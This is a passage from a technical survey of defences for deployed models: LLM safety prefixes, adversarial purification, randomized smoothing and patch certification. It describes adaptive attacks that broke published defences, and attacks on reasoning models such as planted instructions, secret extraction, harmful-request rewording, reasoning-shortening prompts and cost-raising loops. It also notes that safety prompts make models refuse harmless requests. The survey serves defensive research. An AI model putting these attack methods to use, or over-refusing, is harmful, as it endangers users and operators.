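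Later methods have made repair more practical for larger networks. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) edits several layers directly, so the network doesn't grow, and works on ImageNet classifiers. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends repair to higher-dimensional regions. Both methods change the original weights and still need the operator to specify which inputs or regions to correct.

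### Learned prefixes for language models

A language model converts each token into an embedding before processing it. An operator can place a few extra embeddings in front of every prompt and train only those, leaving the model's weights frozen. The extra embeddings don't have to correspond to real words, so gradient descent can adjust them freely. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) used this technique to adapt one model to many tasks.

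*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trains a prefix that moves a deployed model's answers towards those of a safer reference model. The paper reports less toxic and biased text and more refusals of harmful requests. The prefix adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters, which for a model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each.

The per-query overhead is also small. The operator can process the prefix once and store the result for all later prompts, although the model still attends to those 50 positions when it generates each new token. To remove the patch, the operator just leaves out the prefix.

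Fidelity is harder to guarantee with a prefix than with a local repair, because the prefix comes before every prompt and can affect any answer. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* that handwritten safety instructions tend to make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They trained the embeddings of such instructions to make refusal more likely for harmful requests and less likely for harmless ones, which improved safety without a clear loss of general performance.

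A prefix that works on a fixed set of harmful prompts may still fail against an attacker who searches for a prompt that defeats it. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains the prefix against such attacks by updating an attack string and the prefix in turn, much like adversarial training but with the model's weights frozen. RPO, a similar method that adds an optimised string of ordinary tokens to the prompt, was among the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks. A prefix also protects a model only when the operator serves it, since anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the prefix.

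## Purifying inputs and adapting at inference time

Defences that work at inference time run extra computation on each query, either to change the input or to adapt the model to it, whereas a learned prefix or a repaired layer is the same for every query. None of the defences in this section has a proof of robustness, so the only evidence of how robust they are comes from attacks.

Input purification changes the input before the base model classifies it. A typical method searches for a small change that makes the input look as normal as possible:

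$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d} g(x+\delta)$$

The function $g$ measures how suspicious the input looks, and $\varepsilon_d$ limits how much the defence can change each pixel value. The base model then classifies $x+\delta^\star$. The AID-Purifier defence uses an extra network as $g$, trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, and searches for $\delta^\star$ with ten PGD steps.

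Model adaptation adjusts activations or parameters and leaves the input unchanged. One method, closed-loop control, assumes that the distortion an attack causes in the activations grows from layer to layer. It compresses each layer's activations into fewer dimensions, reconstructs them, and adds offsets that reduce the reconstruction error. In one test, each prediction took five forward and four backward passes instead of a single forward pass.

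Input purification and inference-time adaptation both let the defence respond to each image it receives. But an attacker can include either procedure in an adaptive attack and search for an image that still fools the model after the defence has run.

### Nine defences re-evaluated

Croce and colleagues built attacks of this kind for nine defences, seven that purify the input and two that adapt the model. They relied mainly on two techniques. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces steps that block or distort gradients with a simpler function, as evaluators do for quantised models. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging the gradient over several runs of the defence.

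These are five of their results on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Base model alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

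All nine reported figures were too high. Five of the defences used base models that were already robust, and none of the five improved its base model. Four weakened it, but three of these losses were two points or less, so the evidence that the defences don't help is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. The evidence of harm is clearer for AID-Purifier, which lost 5.5 points.

The anti-adversary defence moves each image in the direction that increases the model's confidence in its current answer. This rarely changes the answer, so an adversarial example for the base model also fools the defended one, as with random logit scaling. The high reported robustness came from tests with attacks that use confidence scores. An attack that uses only labels was equally successful with and without the defence.

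SOAP purifies an image by changing it until the model gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. It tries eleven limits on the size of the change and takes five steps for each, for a total of 110 forward and backward passes. Its developers tested it with single-step attacks computed on the base model. Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence and averaged the gradients over the intermediate images, so that every stage of purification moved towards the wrong class.

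ADP added some robustness. It makes ten noisy copies of the image, cleans each one in ten steps with a network trained to remove noise, and averages the classifier's outputs. The original evaluation used BPDA, which approximates gradients, although every step was differentiable and the exact gradient was available. With exact gradients and 200 EOT samples per step, robust accuracy fell to less than half the original figure. Purification also reduced clean accuracy to 86.9%, from the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for the undefended network. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture from 2021 has higher clean accuracy (87.33%) and robust accuracy (60.73%), and needs one pass per query.

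AID-Purifier seemed more useful on the SVHN house-number images, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, though a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. But the base model was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% with standard adversarial training.

### Diffusion purification

Later purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers add Gaussian noise $\xi$ to an image $x_0$:

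$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\xi$$

As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from one towards zero and the noise replaces the image. The model learns to predict the noise, so it can reverse the process in small steps.

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts this reverse process from the user's image. It adds a moderate amount of noise to hide the adversarial perturbation, removes the noise step by step, and gives the result to the unmodified classifier. If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$ and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change an attacker can make at 8/255. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys details that the classifier needs, so the operator again has to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

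The operator doesn't have to retrain the classifier and may be able to use an existing diffusion model that covers the same kind of images. However, purification adds a lot of computation to each query. *ADBM* (2024) notes that the original DiffPure needs dozens of reverse steps, each of which runs a large network. If each step took as long as one classification, 50 steps plus the classification itself would take 51 times as long as classification alone.

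The long chain of steps also makes DiffPure hard to evaluate. Computing the exact gradient requires the intermediate results of every step, which may not fit in memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), they reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with these approximate gradients.

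*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) computed DiffPure's gradients directly and used PGD with EOT, which succeeded more often than AutoAttack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also computed exact gradients, saving memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. Both papers also tested GDMP, a related purifier:

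| Defence | Original claim | 2023 re-evaluation | 2024 re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.84% | 55.96% |
| GDMP | 90.10% | 24.06% | 40.97% |

The re-evaluations differ because they used different attacks, and each figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even the higher DiffPure figure is below the 2021 adversarially trained network's 60.73%. DiffPure makes an undefended classifier much more robust without changing its weights, but adversarial training gives more robustness with far less computation per query.

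The 2023 paper also retested SODEF, the differential-equation layer that Kang and colleagues added to a robust classifier. Attacks using exact gradients lowered the combined model's robust accuracy to 49.28%, compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone. This supports Croce and colleagues' finding that the layer doesn't help.

Developers can cut the overhead by taking fewer, larger reverse steps. *ADBM* includes tests of DiffPure with only five steps. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to purify an image in one step, which reportedly takes about 0.1 seconds. A shorter chain also reduces the computation an attacker needs to obtain exact gradients. An operator therefore can't assume that a one-step purifier keeps the robustness measured for a longer one, especially if the evaluation relied on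 approximate gradients.

### When the model learns to ignore the randomness

DiffPure and ADP are both random, and many simpler defences also transform the input at random, for example by rotating it or adding noise. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most such defences weren't random enough to make optimisation hard for attackers, as developers had hoped. Against random rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 ordinary PGD steps succeeded every time, as did ten steps that each averaged five gradients. The ordinary steps worked without explicit averaging because an iterative attack already averages over the randomness across its steps.

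Stronger randomness lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so developers fine-tune the classifier on randomly transformed images until it gives the same answer whatever the transformation. But the transformation can't protect the model if it no longer affects the answer.

Gao and colleagues proved this for a simple task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the single input $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The undefended classifier uses the sign of $x$. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$ to the input, which makes it noisier and shifts it to the right by 1 on average. Fine-tuning corrects for the shift by moving the decision boundary from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many runs averages out the remaining noise.

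With $\sigma = 1$ and an attacker who can move $x$ by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Boundary moved to match | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The random shift raises this share only because it makes the classifier misclassify many inputs that an attacker could have made it misclassify anyway. Each step that restores clean accuracy lowers the share again, and the majority vote restores the undefended classifier exactly. Robust accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, never rises above its original level.

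The same pattern held on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row, fine-tuning raised the model's clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With strong random noise, an attack that aimed for a particular wrong class almost never worked before fine-tuning and worked much more often afterwards. These tests used a majority vote over 500 predictions, which made the defended model very slow.

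Randomness can still hinder attackers who don't know the transformations and can send only a few queries. It is also the basis of randomized smoothing, which uses many noisy copies of an input to prove that an answer is robust.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, offer another way to use extra computation on each query. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without training them against the attacks. Unlike purification, longer reasoning usually improves performance on ordinary tasks, so the operator uses more computation without necessarily losing fidelity.

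Robustness improved most clearly on tasks where the correct behaviour was unambiguous. In one set, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker used to push a particular wrong answer. The attackers used long series of misleading examples, an AI system that revised its attempts up to 25 times, and embeddings optimised with access to the weights. For most tasks, more reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate, often to nearly zero. The same happened when the model answered questions from web pages that contained planted instructions.

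Reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. The AI attacker could usually find a harmless-sounding wording within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since much of the requested information has legitimate uses. Some answers that the automated judge counted as failures didn't break OpenAI's policies, so part of the result may reflect the judge rather than the model. But an operator with a vague policy will have the same problem, because more reasoning can't settle what the policy doesn't specify.

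Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. When the team tried the successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made the models reason less, which left o1-mini in particular more vulnerable. An operator can monitor for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The models sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, and an attacker could provoke such loops to run up the operator's costs.

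### When attackers can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a token limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. When QwQ-32B's limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, it ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models. The gains are large, but the higher limit allows 160 times as many reasoning tokens.

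These results count only the final answer. OpenAI and some other providers hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the probability that $L$ tokens reveal something is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, but the measured trend was similar. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases where the reasoning contained none of the planted instruction's content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Robustness to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%.

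How much this matters depends on the attack. If a planted instruction appears in the model's reasoning but the model doesn't follow it, the attacker gains nothing. But a password or dangerous instructions in the reasoning are useful to the attacker even if the model refuses in its final answer.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that call tools while reasoning can also take a harmful action before they answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls every time with a limit of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with a limit of 8,000. Wu and colleagues used fairly simple attacks, so a determined attacker might do better.

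### Images and the 2026 follow-ups

Longer reasoning also gave o1 little protection against adversarial images. The success rate of one set of attacks fell only from 46% to 39%, according to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input well enough to follow its instructions. To test this, they compared LLaVA models with different amounts of adversarial training on 200 images, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

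| Model | Clean accuracy, without → with reasoning | Accuracy on attacked images, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA with the FARE encoder | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| LLaVA with heavier adversarial training | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On attacked images, only the two adversarially trained models improved by a statistically significant amount, but a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 differ by only six images. A white-box test gives stronger evidence that these models benefit more. McDonald and colleagues added a defensive instruction to the prompt and repeated it up to five times, which increases computation by lengthening the prompt. The average number of steps the attack needed rose from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the original. Adversarial training reduces fidelity, since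 with reasoning the original model is about ten points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained ones.

Studies from 2026 differ on whether reasoning makes language models more robust. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most held up significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests when they reasoned at length. Its measure of vulnerability under perturbation rose from 20.8% to 33.1% when the reasoning depth doubled from 2,048 to 4,096.

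The content of the model's reasoning may explain some of the disagreement. *RAPO* (2026) measured how much of a small model's reasoning concerned safety. The share was higher when the model refused a harmful request than when a jailbreak succeeded, and it fell as the jailbreaks became more complex. A longer limit may therefore help little if the model spends the extra tokens carrying out the request. The correlation doesn't prove this, though, because a model that is already going to refuse will write more about safety.

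## Certified defences that call the model many times

Randomized smoothing and masking defences provide a proof of robustness, which the purifiers above lack. They run the model on many altered copies of an input and derive a guarantee from how consistent its outputs are. These extra passes require a lot of computation.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input to change that answer. If the majority class wins with probability at least $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size below

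$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, for example, is about 1.28.

An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most of the copies have to keep their label. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, which leaves the majority class with a share of

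$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a shift of 0.2 leaves the majority class with at least 68% of the copies. This lower bound falls to 50% at a shift of 0.32, which is the certified radius. The proof uses nothing about the classifier except $p$, so it applies to any network. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be certified without further assumptions.

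### How many copies a radius requires

The operator can't calculate $p$ exactly and has to estimate it from $n$ noisy copies. To keep the guarantee, the formula needs a lower confidence bound on $p$, and *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives the standard choice as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. This bound is simple when all $n$ copies agree. A class with true probability $p$ wins all $n$ copies with probability $p^n$, so at 99.9% confidence the bound is the value for which $p^n = 0.001$, or $p = 0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives:

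| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. Fewer than ten copies can't certify anything at this confidence level, because the bound stays below one half even if all the predictions match. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the standard procedure abstains in that case.

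The certified radius is largest when every copy gets the same label. If 1% of the copies get a different label, the radius is 0.49 with 1,000 copies and 0.57 with 100,000, and it would be only 0.58 with infinitely many. Extra copies therefore help most on inputs that the model already classifies very consistently.

These radii are small compared with the perturbations used in typical $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, well above the largest radius in the table.

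The operator can raise $\sigma$ to get a larger radius, but more noise hides more of the image. If $p$ is 0.99 at $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.58. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius to 1.16 if $p$ stayed the same, but if the extra noise reduced $p$ to 0.85, the radius would fall to 0.52. On harder images, the majority vote may go to the wrong class, so clean accuracy also falls as $\sigma$ rises.

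### Smoothing an unmodified classifier

Smoothing works with any classifier in principle, but an ordinary one often fails on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for earlier methods with and without noise in training. At a radius of 0.5 in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), smoothing with uniform noise certified 69.8% of images for a classifier trained on noisy images and 10.2% for an ordinary one, about what guessing would achieve.

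*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman and colleagues, 2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy, and the unmodified classifier labels the result. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a classifier. The method needs only the classifier's answers, so a customer of an online image-recognition service can use it. However, Salman and colleagues nearly matched the results of noise-trained classifiers only when they had access to the classifier while training the denoiser.

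Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. A diffusion model expects a particular amount of noise at each step $t$, so the operator picks the step that matches the smoothing noise:

$$\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t} = \sigma^2$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ on the diffusion model's pixel scale, this is the step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$. The operator multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the model predicts the clean image in a single step. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives two reasons for not using many steps the way DiffPure does: they take longer, and their errors accumulate until the result may differ substantially from the original image.

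Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 without training anything. The previous best was 57%, and the original denoised smoothing reached 41%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over a 224×224 image changes each value by only a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Running the method takes extra computation because every noisy copy must pass through a large diffusion model as well as the classifier.

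### Predicting costs less than certifying

An operator who only wants the smoothed model's answer needs far fewer copies than one who wants a certificate. With 20 copies, a majority class with a true probability of 90% almost always gets more than half the votes, but one with a probability of 60% falls short about a quarter of the time. The guarantee applies to the vote over infinitely many copies, so an operator using a small sample should abstain when the vote is close.

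Certification needs more copies because the radius depends on how close $p$ is to one. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the number of passes at thousands to tens of thousands per image. Certifying 10,000 test images with 100,000 copies each takes a billion passes, or about 60 days on a GPU that classifies 192 images per second. The operator can do this once to estimate certified accuracy, then answer users' queries by voting over far fewer copies. But certifying a radius for each incoming image requires the extra computation on every query.

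*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 20 noisy copies to predict and 200 to certify. Measured robustness was up to 30 points higher than certified accuracy. The paper takes this gap as a sign that a bound from 200 copies is conservative, but that explains only part of it. The measured figure also leaves out inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, and the attacks came from a substitute model, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap.

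Several methods reduce the computation needed for certification. Laplace-bridged smoothing calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the model around the input. Its paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses ordinary certificates to calibrate a substitute that needs less computation. The resulting guarantee is marginal, which means it holds on average across inputs instead of for each one. The paper notes that its method can be combined with early stopping, which ends the sampling once the evidence is sufficient.

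*LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which any logit can change. If the top logit leads by $m$, the label can't change within a distance of $m/(2L)$. This guarantee takes one pass to compute and is certain, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong. But the network has to be designed to satisfy the limit, so an operator can't add the guarantee to an ordinary deployed model.

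### PatchCleanser: hiding every possible patch

Smoothing gives no useful protection against an adversarial patch. Turning a 32×32 square from black to white changes the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 55, far beyond any radius that smoothing can certify. But a patch alters only one region of the image, so a defence can try to cover that region.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers the image with one mask after another, choosing the masks so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks placed $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide. On a 224×224 image with a 32×32 patch, 36 masks of 64×64 pixels are enough, and each hides 8% of the image. An operator who can use only four masks needs each to be 128×128 pixels, which hides a third of the image.

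The model first classifies the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, for each mask whose answer differs from the majority, PatchCleanser keeps that mask in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the model's answer stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that minority answer. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

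This double masking has a certificate that is easy to check. If the model classifies a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser misclassify it:

- The masks can't all agree on a wrong label, because one of them hides the patch and gives the correct answer.
- A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer.
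- If the correct answer is in the minority, it survives, because the mask that gave it by hiding the patch leaves no attacked pixels for the second round.

With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs to check, including each mask paired with itself. When the model is in use, most clean images need only the first 36 passes. An image that causes those passes to disagree needs more, so an attacker can slow the service even without changing its answers. The paper offers a variant whose worst-case computation grows linearly with the number of masks instead of quadratically. This variant has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy.

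The researchers measured the trade-off with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a grid of small squares. These are the results for 5,000 ImageNet images and a patch covering 2% of the image:

| Number of masks | Delay per image | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.8 ms | 82.7% | 44.3% |
| 36 | 672.4 ms | 83.8% | 62.2% |

The undefended model takes 16.7 ms and has 84.8% clean accuracy on the full test set. PatchCleanser with 36 masks therefore loses only about one point of clean accuracy but takes 40 times as long on a single GPU.

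In a separate test on 1,000 images, measured accuracy under attack fell from 77.2% to 69.9% when the researchers gave the attack more steps and more patch locations. Certified accuracy stayed at 63.6%.

### Where the masking guarantee is weak

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the patch's maximum size and its shape. Certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch. If the operator underestimates the size, there may be no mask that covers the whole patch, and the proof no longer applies.

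Protecting against more shapes or several patches requires more masks. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two such squares.

PatchCleanser's results also vary widely between classes. It certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of images labelled "screen". Small objects are generally harder to certify because a mask or patch can cover them completely.

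PatchCleanser can use any classifier without retraining, but its certified accuracy may then be low, because the classifier has to recognise images with two pieces missing and many ordinary classifiers can't. Training on images with two random squares blanked out raised a CIFAR-10 ResNet's certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8%, and its clean accuracy from 94.3% to 97.8%. An ImageNet ViT's certified accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62.1%. *CertMask* (2025), a later masking defence, uses the same kind of training.

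The difference was even larger in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). Mask-aware training raised the share of traffic-sign images that PatchCleanser certified from 1.7% to 53.5% with one network and from 4.8% to 60.0% with another. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points, respectively.

The paper also tested actual patches designed against the undefended models. Without mask training, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 72.8% for one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other. With mask training, the defended networks reached 80.9% and 85.7%. The results come from 2,000 test images and a single training run for each setting, but the gains in certified accuracy are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

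### PatchGuard: limiting what a patch can reach

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the network so that one pass is enough. A convolutional network computes features at many positions in the image and combines them into an answer. A feature's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50 this region is 483×483 pixels, larger than the 224×224 image, so even a small patch can influence most of the features.

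A patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of features pointing to a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%, but made 99.9% of the final answers wrong. It had this effect because the extremely large feature values it produces dominate the network's average over all positions.

PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, such as BagNet, which can have fields of 17×17 pixels. The number of features that a patch can corrupt along each side of the feature map is at most

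$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where $p$ is the patch width, $r$ the width of the receptive field, and $s$ the distance between the centres of neighbouring fields. With $p = 32$, $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, this is $48/8 = 6$, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 features. The whole map has about 26×26, or 676. For ResNet-50, with $r = 483$ and $s = 32$, the formula gives 17, but the map has only seven features per side, so the bound rules out nothing.

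PatchGuard then looks for a cluster of features with unusually strong evidence for one class and removes it before combining the rest. An attacker can create large values, which PatchGuard removes, or small ones, which may not outweigh the clean features. For some images, PatchGuard provably resists both strategies.

PatchGuard adds little computation to a single pass, but each of its features covers only 17×17 pixels, so they can't capture the overall shape of an object. On ImageNet, it has 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser has far higher clean and certified accuracy but needs dozens of passes.

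### PatchCURE: choosing where to split the network

PatchCURE combines two approaches, small receptive fields and double masking. It applies the masking to features from early layers that have small receptive fields, so only the remaining layers have to process the masked copies.

Xiang and colleagues built the main version from ViT-B, which has 12 attention layers and divides the image into 14×14 squares called tokens. In an ordinary ViT, every token exchanges information with every other token in each layer, so a patch could corrupt all of them after one layer. PatchCURE limits this exchange in the first $k$ layers to separate groups of tokens, which can be full-height stripes or small blocks. For each image, it then does the following:

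1. It runs the first $k$ layers once.
2. It applies double masking to the resulting features, with masks large enough to hide every group that a patch could touch.
3. It runs the remaining $12-k$ layers and the final classifier on each masked copy.

The split point $k$ determines how much computation the masked copies share. At $k = 0$, every copy goes through the whole network, as in PatchCleanser. At $k = 12$, only an averaging step and a linear classifier remain after the split, so even dozens of copies add very little computation.

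The shape of the groups also affects how much of the image a mask must hide. A 32-pixel patch can touch two neighbouring stripes, each two tokens (32 pixels) wide, so the mask must hide 29% of the image. With 2×2-token blocks, the patch can touch four blocks, which cover 8% of the image. Smaller masks make certification easier, but smaller groups leave each feature with less information.

These results are for ImageNet and a patch covering 2% of the image, measured on one workstation GPU:

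| Design | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Two-token stripes, $k=12$ | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Two-token stripes, $k=11$ | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| Two-token stripes, $k=9$ | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| Two-token stripes, $k=6$ | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| Two-token stripes, $k=0$ | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
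| One-token stripes, $k=12$ | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| One-token stripes, $k=0$ | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| 2×2 blocks, $k=12$ | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| 2×2 blocks, $k=0$ | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

The fastest design runs almost as fast as the undefended model and certifies 44.2% of images, but it loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy. Most of this loss comes from the stripes, since the same striped network without masking has 79.4% clean accuracy.

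Moving the split from $k=12$ to $k=0$ with two-token stripes adds 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.6 points of certified accuracy, but cuts speed by a factor of almost ten. A large gain in certified accuracy requires smaller masks as well. To serve 190 images per second, an operator would need one such GPU for the fastest design and 95 for the most robust one.

Some settings are not on the Pareto frontier. For this patch size, one-token stripes at $k=12$ beat 2×2 blocks at $k=12$ on all three measures, although the blocks are more robust to larger patches. The faster PatchCleanser setting is quicker and more robust than one-token stripes at $k=0$, but only half a percentage point less accurate on clean images.

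The operator can also use a larger network. ViT-L with two-token stripes and all 24 layers in the first part runs at 58.0 images per second, about as fast as ViT-B split at $k=9$. It has slightly higher clean accuracy (80.3%) and certified accuracy (47.7%), but it needs 1,203 MB of GPU memory instead of 516 MB.

Results on other datasets are uneven. The $k=6$ design has over 95% clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it certifies 70.3% of images on CIFAR-10 and only 33.8% on SVHN.

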